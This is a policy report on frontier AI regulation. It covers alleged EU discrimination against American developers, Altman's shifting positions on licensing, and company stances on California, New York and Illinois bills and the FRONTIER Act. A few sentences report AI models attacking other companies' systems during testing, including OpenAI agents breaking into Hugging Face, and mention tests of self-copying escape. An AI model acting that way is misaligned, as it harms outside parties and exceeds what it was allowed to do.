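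A model above the threshold may also not be on sale in Europe. Meta was still training one of the listed models, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI made its estimate. Official information would be better than any of these estimates, and the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### The best American case

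Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American companies pay most of the cost of compliance, whatever the EU intended. She points out that American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and that 7 of the 12 developers above the threshold are American, while only one is European. But a company that sells more in a market usually pays more to follow that market's rules. Under the national-treatment rule, the Americans would still have to show that Mistral or another European competitor gained an advantage.

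Nagrath also objects that fines are based on worldwide turnover, which includes income from unrelated businesses. She cites the Act's highest ceiling, 7 percent, but the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, the 3 percent ceiling is about $8.5 billion, or 65 percent of the $13 billion a year that it expected from AI. A company whose only revenue was $13 billion from AI could pay at most $390 million for the same violation.

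That difference comes from Microsoft's other businesses, not its nationality. A large French conglomerate would face it too, while OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because they earn their money from AI. However, most developers with huge unrelated businesses are American or Chinese. The ceiling is only a maximum, and the Act does not prevent the Commission from setting fines according to a company's AI business. Doing so could answer much of this objection.

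The Americans' best evidence of a protectionist motive is the history of the threshold. After Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied in 2023, the compromise reserved the heavier duties mainly for models above a threshold that perhaps only OpenAI's GPT-4 met at first. An American negotiator could reasonably conclude that European governments had protected their own start-ups.

But the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed instead would have spared OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral, which makes a plan to burden Americans less likely. Mistral has also lost that protection if Epoch AI's estimates for its two large models are right. The Commission could still restore it by accepting an argument from Mistral that its models pose no systemic risk. Accepting that argument from Mistral but rejecting it from an American company with a similar model would be strong evidence of favouritism.

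The same concern applies to enforcement, because officials can apply a neutral law unevenly. The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it has to choose which companies to examine first. If it starts with the most capable models, it will examine mostly American companies, and the list may look much the same as if it had chosen them for being American.

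The known requests for information do not establish whether the Commission is targeting American companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. Both also told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The incidents give the Commission a reason to question them wherever they are based. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. Since the Commission has not published the full list, outsiders cannot tell whether it put similar questions to Mistral.

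The Commission's next steps should be more informative. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had not published a detailed training summary. They appear to have the same failing, so outsiders can compare how the Commission treats them. If it fined only the American companies among those that still had no summary, the claim of selective enforcement would become much stronger.

### The EU's reply

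The Commission answered the Trade Representative's threat by saying that its digital rules create a level playing field and that it applies them "fairly and without discrimination". Both the accusation and this reply cover all the EU's digital laws at once, and evidence that one law is fair would not show that the others are. After Trump's threat in August 2025, the Commission's spokeswoman Paula Pinho defended the EU's sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. Her defence answers an objection to European regulation as such but not a charge of discrimination, because a government with the right to regulate could still do so unfairly.

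When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen gave a reason more specific to AI. In a statement quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, she said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" and described the Act as "risk-based". On this view, American companies have the most duties because they make most of the powerful models. The argument depends on how well training compute predicts a model's danger. If a European model trained just below the compute threshold were as capable as an American one above it, the Commission would have to use its power to designate the European model, or the argument would be much weaker.

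### What would make the rules more equal

If American officials mainly wanted equal treatment, they could ask the EU to lower the threshold, publish its reasons for choosing which companies to investigate, or apply the systemic-risk duties to any European model that matched a covered American one. Each change would extend the rules to more competitors or make uneven enforcement easier to detect. Nagrath instead recommends that Europe simplify its regulations, and Puzder has asked it to stop fining American companies so heavily. Those changes would lower American companies' costs without requiring anything more of Mistral. They may be good policy, but a developer could support them and still object to the AI Act even if its European competitors had to follow it too.

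## What became of the 2023 call for a US licensing agency?

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a new federal agency to license the most capable AI models, so that companies would need permission before releasing them. This would have been stricter in one respect than the EU's AI Act, which lets companies release models without permission and holds them accountable to the Commission afterwards. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring prior approval would be disastrous.

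### What Altman asked for

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman named three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put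 a company out of business by revoking its licence, Altman said it clearly should.

Altman's prepared statement was more cautious than what he told Senators Kennedy and Graham. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government "should consider" licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Licensing lets the government refuse a company permission, while registration only requires the company to report what it is doing. A senator could therefore have claimed that a bill requiring only registration followed the written statement, but not that it followed what Altman told Kennedy and Graham.

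Altman described two ways to set the threshold to Senator Jon Ossoff, but did not say exactly where it should be. He said the easiest was to base it on the compute used in training, and regulators could raise or lower the limit as algorithms improved. He preferred to base it on dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create new biological agents.

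These two methods could cover different companies. Suppose one company trains a large model that is poor at biology, while another trains a smaller model on biological data until it can help design a virus. A compute threshold might cover only the first company, and a capability threshold only the second. An agency can estimate compute before training begins, but it usually has to test a finished model to learn what it can do. This makes a capability threshold hard to use for a licence to develop a model, which Altman's proposal included.

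### Whom the licence would bind

Altman wanted the rule to cover his own company and its closest competitors. He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other companies in the lead. He did not want regulation to slow start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects, but said they would still have to follow some rules because smaller models can also cause great harm.

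Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over much of what came from abroad. Altman answered that the United States should "lead here and do things first", but that a system would eventually need to be global to be effective. He compared such a system to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He thought other countries might join because American companies had so much influence over the supply of advanced chips.

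Altman's position in 2023 therefore differed somewhat from the universality argument. He did not refuse to act until his competitors were bound by rules, and OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. He also did not make American rules depend on Chinese ones. But when Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

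Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a global version of the agency in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). This international authority would cover efforts above a threshold of capability or computing resources, and could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how companies released their models. Companies could start by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year, an idea close to the one Amodei put forward in 2026.

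OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It said the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. At the hearing, Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In later written answers to senators, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models likely to be "more capable than models that have been previously shown to be safe".

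This limit helps explain how Altman could ask for licences in Washington on 16 May and talk about leaving Europe on 24 May. The draft AI Act would have put duties on models that OpenAI was already selling. The American licence might not have applied to any existing model, in which case OpenAI would have had no new duties under it at first.

On 25 May, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own proposal, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It also called for a new agency to license highly capable models, but added licences for the data centres that run them. That would have extended the rule to cloud companies, including Microsoft and its competitors Amazon and Google. A large cloud company could probably meet such a requirement more easily than a small one. But data centres are also a practical place to enforce a rule, since a developer cannot train a frontier model without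 one.

IBM disagreed with this approach, and its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she answered "I don't think so", although she accepted that some tools might need a licence. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses and was not in OpenAI's position at the frontier, so each company favoured the kind of rule that suited it, though that doesn't show that either was insincere.

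### Would a licence protect the leaders?

Critics argued in 2023 that licensing would protect OpenAI from competition. At the hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a licensing agency, warned of rules that appear to achieve something but only "keep out the little players," who can't afford to comply. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

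A licensing requirement can favour established companies even if it applies equally to every applicant. Suppose an agency takes six months to approve each new frontier model. A company that earns $1 billion a year from an approved model will take in about $500 million while it waits for approval of its next one. A start-up waiting for approval of its first frontier model will earn nothing from it but still have to pay for staff and computing, and if it runs out of money, the established company will have one fewer competitor.

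Altman's threshold addresses part of this criticism, because most start-ups would never train a model large enough to need a licence. He also warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". But a start-up would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI. The threshold also would not help a developer that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model, because an agency might refuse to license a model that nobody could withdraw.

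Altman told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier had some benefit because the government would have fewer to watch closely, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. The argument is reasonable but also convenient for a company that expects to be one of the few. Congress could have reduced the conflict by setting a short deadline for the agency's decisions and paying for small applicants' tests.

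Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career enforcing laws, told the witnesses that unless an agency had money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". A weak agency would approve whatever the leading companies submitted, and its approval might make the public trust models that nobody had properly checked.

### The bills that took up the idea

Blumenthal also said that many industries claim to be "in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then oppose every rule. He thought the witnesses' willingness to accept rules was genuine. Senators then wrote several proposals that would have tested that willingness.

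| Proposal | Main coverage | What a developer would need | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | A licence, with testing before release | A new independent body |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | The most powerful frontier models | A review of safeguards before release | A new office in the Commerce Department |
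| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Participation in a federal testing programme before release | The Energy Department |

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was a one-page outline, not a bill. It mostly resembled Altman's proposal, but it named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman had wanted to license only models more capable than those already on sale. The framework would also have let people sue AI companies for harm, as Hawley had suggested. OpenAI could therefore have supported licensing and still objected to this framework.

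Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the subcommittee four days after the senators published the framework. He welcomed it and supported licences for advanced models in high-risk uses. On the scale used for other proposals, this counts as backing a provision rather than making a general call for regulation, because the senators had already put their outline in writing. But Smith could not yet know the threshold, the fees or the penalties.

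In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework on extreme risks, meaning the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The December 2024 bill grew out of this framework. The bill left out the broader concerns of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, such as facial recognition, and so came closer to Altman's idea of rules for a few very dangerous capabilities. But the senators introduced it in the last weeks of a session of Congress and it lapsed almost immediately, so a company would have risked almost nothing by endorsing it then.

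Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A developer that released a covered model without taking part in the testing programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill stated its threshold, regulator and penalty, so a company could tell fairly well what it would be accepting. It applied to models released in American commerce, including those from Chinese developers, though the government would find it harder to collect the fine from a company in China.

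Altman's 2023 testimony shows at most that OpenAI backed the principle of licensing at the time. He testified before the senators wrote these texts, so his testimony cannot count as support for any of them.

### The 2025 testimony

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing about how the United States could win the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy regulation. He asked how harmful it would be for the country to follow the EU and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

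Altman could have objected to several parts of Cruz's question and still wanted a narrow licence for a few extremely capable models. Cruz described the system as heavy-handed, appeared to be asking about AI in general, and linked prior approval to the EU, although the AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. But Altman did not distinguish a narrow licence from the system Cruz described, and a senator who heard his answer would probably not have guessed that he had once proposed a licensing agency.

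### Why the position changed

The explanation most favourable to Altman is that his 2023 proposal was always narrow. On this reading, he wanted licences only for future models, not for the whole industry, so he could consistently oppose the broad system that Cruz described. His answer to Hirono, his written answers and OpenAI's post all support this reading, and all date from long before he had any change of position to explain.

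The narrower reading explains why Altman rejected Cruz's version, but not why he offered no version of his own. In 2023, he suggested that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for requiring a licence. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Known threats are not the same as new ones, but the models were moving towards his threshold, so by his own reasoning he had more cause to mention licensing in 2025 than in 2023.

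The change of government explains more of this. According to CSIS, President Joe Biden's administration made safety central to its policy and issued an executive order on AI risks in 2023, while President Trump's administration turned to deregulation and the race with China. The Republicans who now led the Senate agreed with Trump. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), the record of a September 2025 hearing, quotes Senator Ted Budd as saying that many had feared Biden's order was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach". At the same hearing, Cruz announced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations. A company that needed these politicians' goodwill had a reason to stop asking for a licensing agency, whatever it thought about the risks.

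Political convenience could also explain the 2023 testimony. Blumenthal, Hawley and Graham were interested in strict rules, and Altman agreed with much of what they suggested. Within seconds, he accepted Graham's idea of revoking licences. Both testimonies are consistent with an executive who tends to tell each committee what it wants to hear, but also with one who adjusts his requests to what Congress might pass.

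Competition with China is a weaker explanation, because Altman had already named it as a danger of regulation in 2023 and still asked for an agency. He may have considered it more urgent after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. A licence to develop models would have delayed American companies but not DeepSeek, whereas a licence to sell models in the United States would have delayed both in that market. If China had been Altman's main concern, he could have asked Congress to license sales but not development.

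OpenAI's commercial interests had changed too. In 2023, it had the most capable model, and requiring a licence for later models might have slowed the companies trying to catch up. By 2025, several competitors had similar models and OpenAI was releasing new ones more often, so licensing delays would have hurt it too. This explanation fits both testimonies. It fits less well with Altman's request to put the pressure on OpenAI and Google and spare smaller companies, although sparing companies that posed no threat would have done OpenAI little harm. Marcus, who was critical of OpenAI, told the senators in 2023 that anyone sitting next to Altman could tell that his fears were sincere. Altman may have been motivated by both those fears and OpenAI's commercial interests.

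After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable systems. CSIS reports that its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe". The order that Trump issued in June let companies give the government early access but did not require it. That summer, OpenAI began to call for mandatory federal rules again. Trump had also been president in May 2025, so a change of administration cannot explain this second reversal, but the White House's own interest in pre-release testing had made it politically easier to ask for such rules.

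A federal system of prior approval would have covered Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI, and Altman rejected it anyway. He may have had good reasons, since a slow or incompetent agency could do real harm. But the explanations for his position all concern the burden of the rule or competition from abroad, and Congress could not have addressed either by applying the rule to more American companies.

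## Why did developers oppose state laws, and what did they ask for instead?

Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman had asked for in 2023, and state legislators began writing their own frontier rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and the lighter SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. These rules are local, but they can still cover most of a developer's American competitors. According to the veto message on SB 1047 from the Office of the Governor of California (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state.

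The table shows who each law applies to and where the main developers stood. It classifies each reason they gave as competitive disadvantage, the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws, or objection to the law's content. A cell is empty where the company's position is unclear.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
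|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binds** | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train; also some suppliers of computing power | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Companies that develop, deploy or operate models above 10^26 operations in New York | Frontier developers |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed: patchwork cost, competitive disadvantage | Silent on the bill, but sought a way around state duties: patchwork cost, competitive disadvantage | Said in 2026 that it had supported it | Said in 2026 that it had supported it |
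| **Anthropic** | Backed provisions: remaining objections to content | Endorsed, though it preferred a federal law to a patchwork | | Supported |
| **Google** | Opposed: objection to content, patchwork cost | Silent; a trade group objected to content | A trade group opposed it: objection to content, patchwork cost | |
| **Meta** | Opposed: objection to content | Silent until the governor signed it | Trade groups opposed it | |
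| **xAI** | Endorsed by Elon Musk, its chief executive | Silent | Silent | |

The entries for xAI and the trade groups come from the Future of Life Institute.

### The objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have put heavy duties on developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before training it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess its risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

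The bill's duties would have applied to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so none could object that the others were exempt. Meta objected to the duties themselves. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He meant that there were no agreed benchmarks yet for the tests the bill required. He also called its obligations on open-source developers unrealistic. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open-source models or cover start-ups.

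Meta argued that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held responsible for whatever other people did with them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A federal law with the same duties would have created the same problem. Binding OpenAI and Google too would not have helped Meta, because they kept the weights of their best models private and could have met the duties more easily.

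The Markup reported that Google warned the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, although a Reuters report in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. The warning was about the state losing business, not about a particular competitor escaping the rule. Google also argued that state oversight could fragment regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute. Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter opposing the bill.

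Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and DeepSeek came close to the best American models within four months anyway. Chinese developers clearly did not need the bill to catch up, though this doesn't show that it would have been harmless.

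### OpenAI's request for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, in its letter of 21 August 2024 opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. This objection is about who is competent to regulate, so it doesn't quite fit any of the three grounds in the table. It is reasonable, because a state board would probably know less about weapons than the agencies that handle classified information about them.

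Kwon also said that federal policy would encourage innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws". He argued that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, and that a clear federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. A federal law would stop a developer from avoiding the rules by moving to Texas. But it would bind a developer in Hangzhou only if Congress wrote it to cover everyone who sells in the United States, and Kwon did not ask for that.

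The letter was also vague about what federal rules OpenAI would accept. Kwon named three federal bills the company supported. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. The CREATE AI Act would have given more researchers access to computing resources, and the third bill concerned AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or write a safety plan. He also praised the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House. He did not mention the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which had proposed federal licences eleven months earlier.

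Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon's letter objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves, so Wiener was nearly right. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI also opposed the bill's requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports, but the letter contains neither objection.

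Kwon's letter asked for federal rules in general, so it counts as backing the principle of federal regulation and opposing the California bill. If OpenAI's only objection was that a state would enforce the bill's duties, it could have offered to accept the same duties in a federal law. That offer would have been a clear case of the universality argument and given members of Congress a text to work from.

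Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the same bill on the same day. He agreed that in theory the risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but he doubted that Congress would act in time, and thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. Anthropic (2024) expected companies like itself to be able to meet the cost of compliance. Legislators had adopted many of the amendments it wanted, such as removing a new regulator that would have issued detailed guidance. Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

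In that letter, Amodei stopped short of asking Newsom to sign the bill. He still worried that under its terms the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred, audits might stray from the main safety issues, and companies would have too little time to report incidents. But he also gave a competitive reason for the bill, which was that it would make every company adopt a safety policy and be honest about it. Some companies had no such policy, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

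The two companies gave opposite advice even though they had similar competitors and would have had the same duties. They disagreed about how soon the danger might arrive and whether Congress would act first. Amodei's doubts about Congress proved justified, since OpenAI was still urging it to pass mandatory rules two years later.

### SB 53 and the EU Code

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations. The bill relies on disclosure, requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who warn of dangers.

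The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed the bill further in response to its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the new threshold, the new maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

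Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last of these amendments. It still preferred a federal law but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without the bill, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener used the same phrase and said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

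Anthropic used the universality argument to support a state law. Even a state rule can remove most of the disadvantage of acting alone if it covers a developer's main American competitors. As with the EU Code, Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, because it already published much of what the bill required. But Anthropic said that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so the bill would probably have given it only a small advantage over them.

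OpenAI asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. It made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August that named no particular bill.

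Under this proposal, California would have treated a developer as compliant if it had signed the Code, whether or not it followed the Code. OpenAI would have complied from the first day, because it had already announced that it would sign and had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models. Anthropic and Google had signed the Code too. Meta had refused, so it would have had to make a federal agreement or meet the state's requirements directly. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Lehane did not explain whether that would count.

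California would also have lost much of its power to enforce its own rules. If OpenAI had signed the Code and then ignored it, the state would have had to rely on the European Commission, which could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Agreements with CAISI were voluntary. A narrower proposal could have avoided these problems, for example by letting developers file the same risk report in Brussels and Sacramento while California kept the power to penalize developers for false statements.

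Lehane objected mainly to the burden of complying with a patchwork of state laws, which his proposal would have reduced. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) cited 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that conflicting rules could slow innovation "without improving safety". Lehane acknowledged that the Code already required much of what California was considering. This overlap makes the complaint about duplication more plausible, but it also suggests that the California duties would have added little work.

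He also said that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. His proposal would not have bound the Chinese companies either, and none of the leading ones had signed the Code. Letting OpenAI use its signature in California would still have reduced its disadvantage by lowering its costs.

Lehane's request to exempt smaller developers had less bearing on SB 53, because the Assembly committee had already proposed the $100 million revenue threshold in July. In September, the bill also allowed the state's emergency services office to designate federal laws or guidance that met certain conditions. This would recognize some federal standards, as Lehane wanted, but not the EU Code.

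Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. GovTech calls OpenAI and Meta two of the bill's most vocal opponents, but Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites a Politico report that neither company publicly opposed it. Some of the confusion comes from the letter, in which OpenAI resisted new state duties without urging anyone to reject SB 53 by name. On this report's scale, OpenAI counts as silent on the bill.

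After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path to harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Fortune (2025). The governor had already decided by then, so neither statement shows that the company had wanted the bill to pass.

### Preemption without federal duties

OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange to the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It suggested that the federal government protect developers from state rules on frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. As in the later letter to Newsom, a voluntary agreement would have replaced duties that a state could enforce.

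That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans had included in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Mintz, 2025). The ban would have stopped states from regulating all AI companies alike, without requiring an agreement or imposing federal safety duties on frontier developers in return. A company concerned only about the cost of complying with different state laws could have supported it, but it would not have helped a company that needed a law to stop its rivals from cutting corners.

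The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had promoted the ban also voted to drop it once it was certain to fail. Semafor attributes the failure to opposition among Republicans.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta both supported federal preemption in 2025, while Google called for federal leadership and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. xAI took no public position. These positions concern the general principle, so they don't show that any of the companies endorsed the ban as written.

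Anthropic opposed the ban. Amodei shared its supporters' concern about inconsistent laws, but he wanted states to be able to set transparency and safety standards while there was no federal standard. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that it preferred federal regulation. The Future of Life Institute thinks this departed from Amodei's view, but he had said much the same about SB 1047 in 2024. Both times, Anthropic wanted a federal law and was willing to accept state laws until Congress passed one.

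President Trump tried again to limit state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the administration still needed Congress to override them. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "comprehensive national legislative framework", as quoted by Semafor. The White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose duties for frontier developers comparable to California's.

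The White House was the main backer of both measures. They were consistent with what OpenAI, Meta and Google had said about preemption in 2025, but those general statements do not show that the companies supported the texts the government later wrote. The framework would have been a useful test of any company's claim that it objected to state laws only because they were not national. If such a company also wanted binding safety duties for its competitors, it should have asked Congress to add them.

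### Reverse federalism

By June 2026, Republican efforts to override state laws quickly had lost momentum, according to Semafor. OpenAI now recommended that Congress build on the states' laws, including Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported and Semafor describes as relatively strong. This approach, OpenAI's "reverse federalism," depends on the states first adopting similar safeguards.

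States could reduce the cost of complying with a patchwork of laws before Congress acts by adopting the same text. Suppose three states have different laws, and each costs a company 1 unit, for a total of 3. If the laws were identical, the company could prepare one set of reports for all three states, and its total cost would fall towards 1. A company that mainly objected to inconsistent rules should welcome this. It would not help a company that objected to the duties themselves, because more states would then impose them. It would also do little to help a company compete with a rival in China that the laws do not bind.

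OpenAI may have changed its position because it could no longer expect a quick federal ban on state laws. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption". A company that can't stop state laws has good reason to want them to match each other, and to want any federal law to resemble the ones it already follows.

In September 2026, Lehane gave a different explanation. He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, but did not say which. He said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and they needed only Newsom's signature.

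| Bill | What it would do | Who would have the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Companies that offer such chatbots |
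| AB 1864 | Require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders under federal standards | Gene-synthesis providers and equipment makers |

We can learn less than usual from OpenAI's endorsement of these nearly enacted bills because, as Lehane described them, three of the four put their main duties on other organizations. The fourth, SB 1119, could affect ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) had already told Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, and noted that the bill built on safety measures the company had long supported. None of the four would have directly required OpenAI to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

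Lehane's other proposals are better evidence of a change. He said OpenAI had asked California to make companies notify an organization promptly if their models broke into its systems during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident this duty would have covered. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the cost of stricter requirements could create a "moat" around OpenAI by slowing smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against burdening small developers a year earlier. That risk depends on which companies a new duty covers, and SB 53 already reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

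Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. OpenAI can have supported SB 53 only after the legislature passed it, because it had not endorsed the bill and its letter to Newsom had sought a way for companies like itself to avoid separate state requirements. The later support still matters, because a company that accepts an existing law is less likely to ask Congress to remove it.

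California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy the bill's opponents. In 2026, Lehane said that OpenAI supported requiring independent audits in a frontier safety bill before the Massachusetts legislature. That requirement would presumably apply to OpenAI itself. He still preferred that Congress require audits, because federal officials could set consistent standards for auditors and protect sensitive information.

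## Whom would the federal frontier bills of 2026 bind?

When Lehane asked Congress to require audits, the House already had a bill to require them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. They developed it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would apply to American companies and to foreign companies that do business with the United States, but the heaviest duties would fall on the few companies that earn and spend the most.

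### Foreign companies and American commerce

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

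Interstate and foreign commerce means trade between American states or between the United States and other countries. A company in Paris that sells to customers in Chicago takes part in it, as does a San Francisco company that sells only to Brazil, but a company in Hangzhou that sells only in China and Brazil does not. The bill would therefore cover American developers wherever they sell, but foreign developers only if they do some business with the United States.

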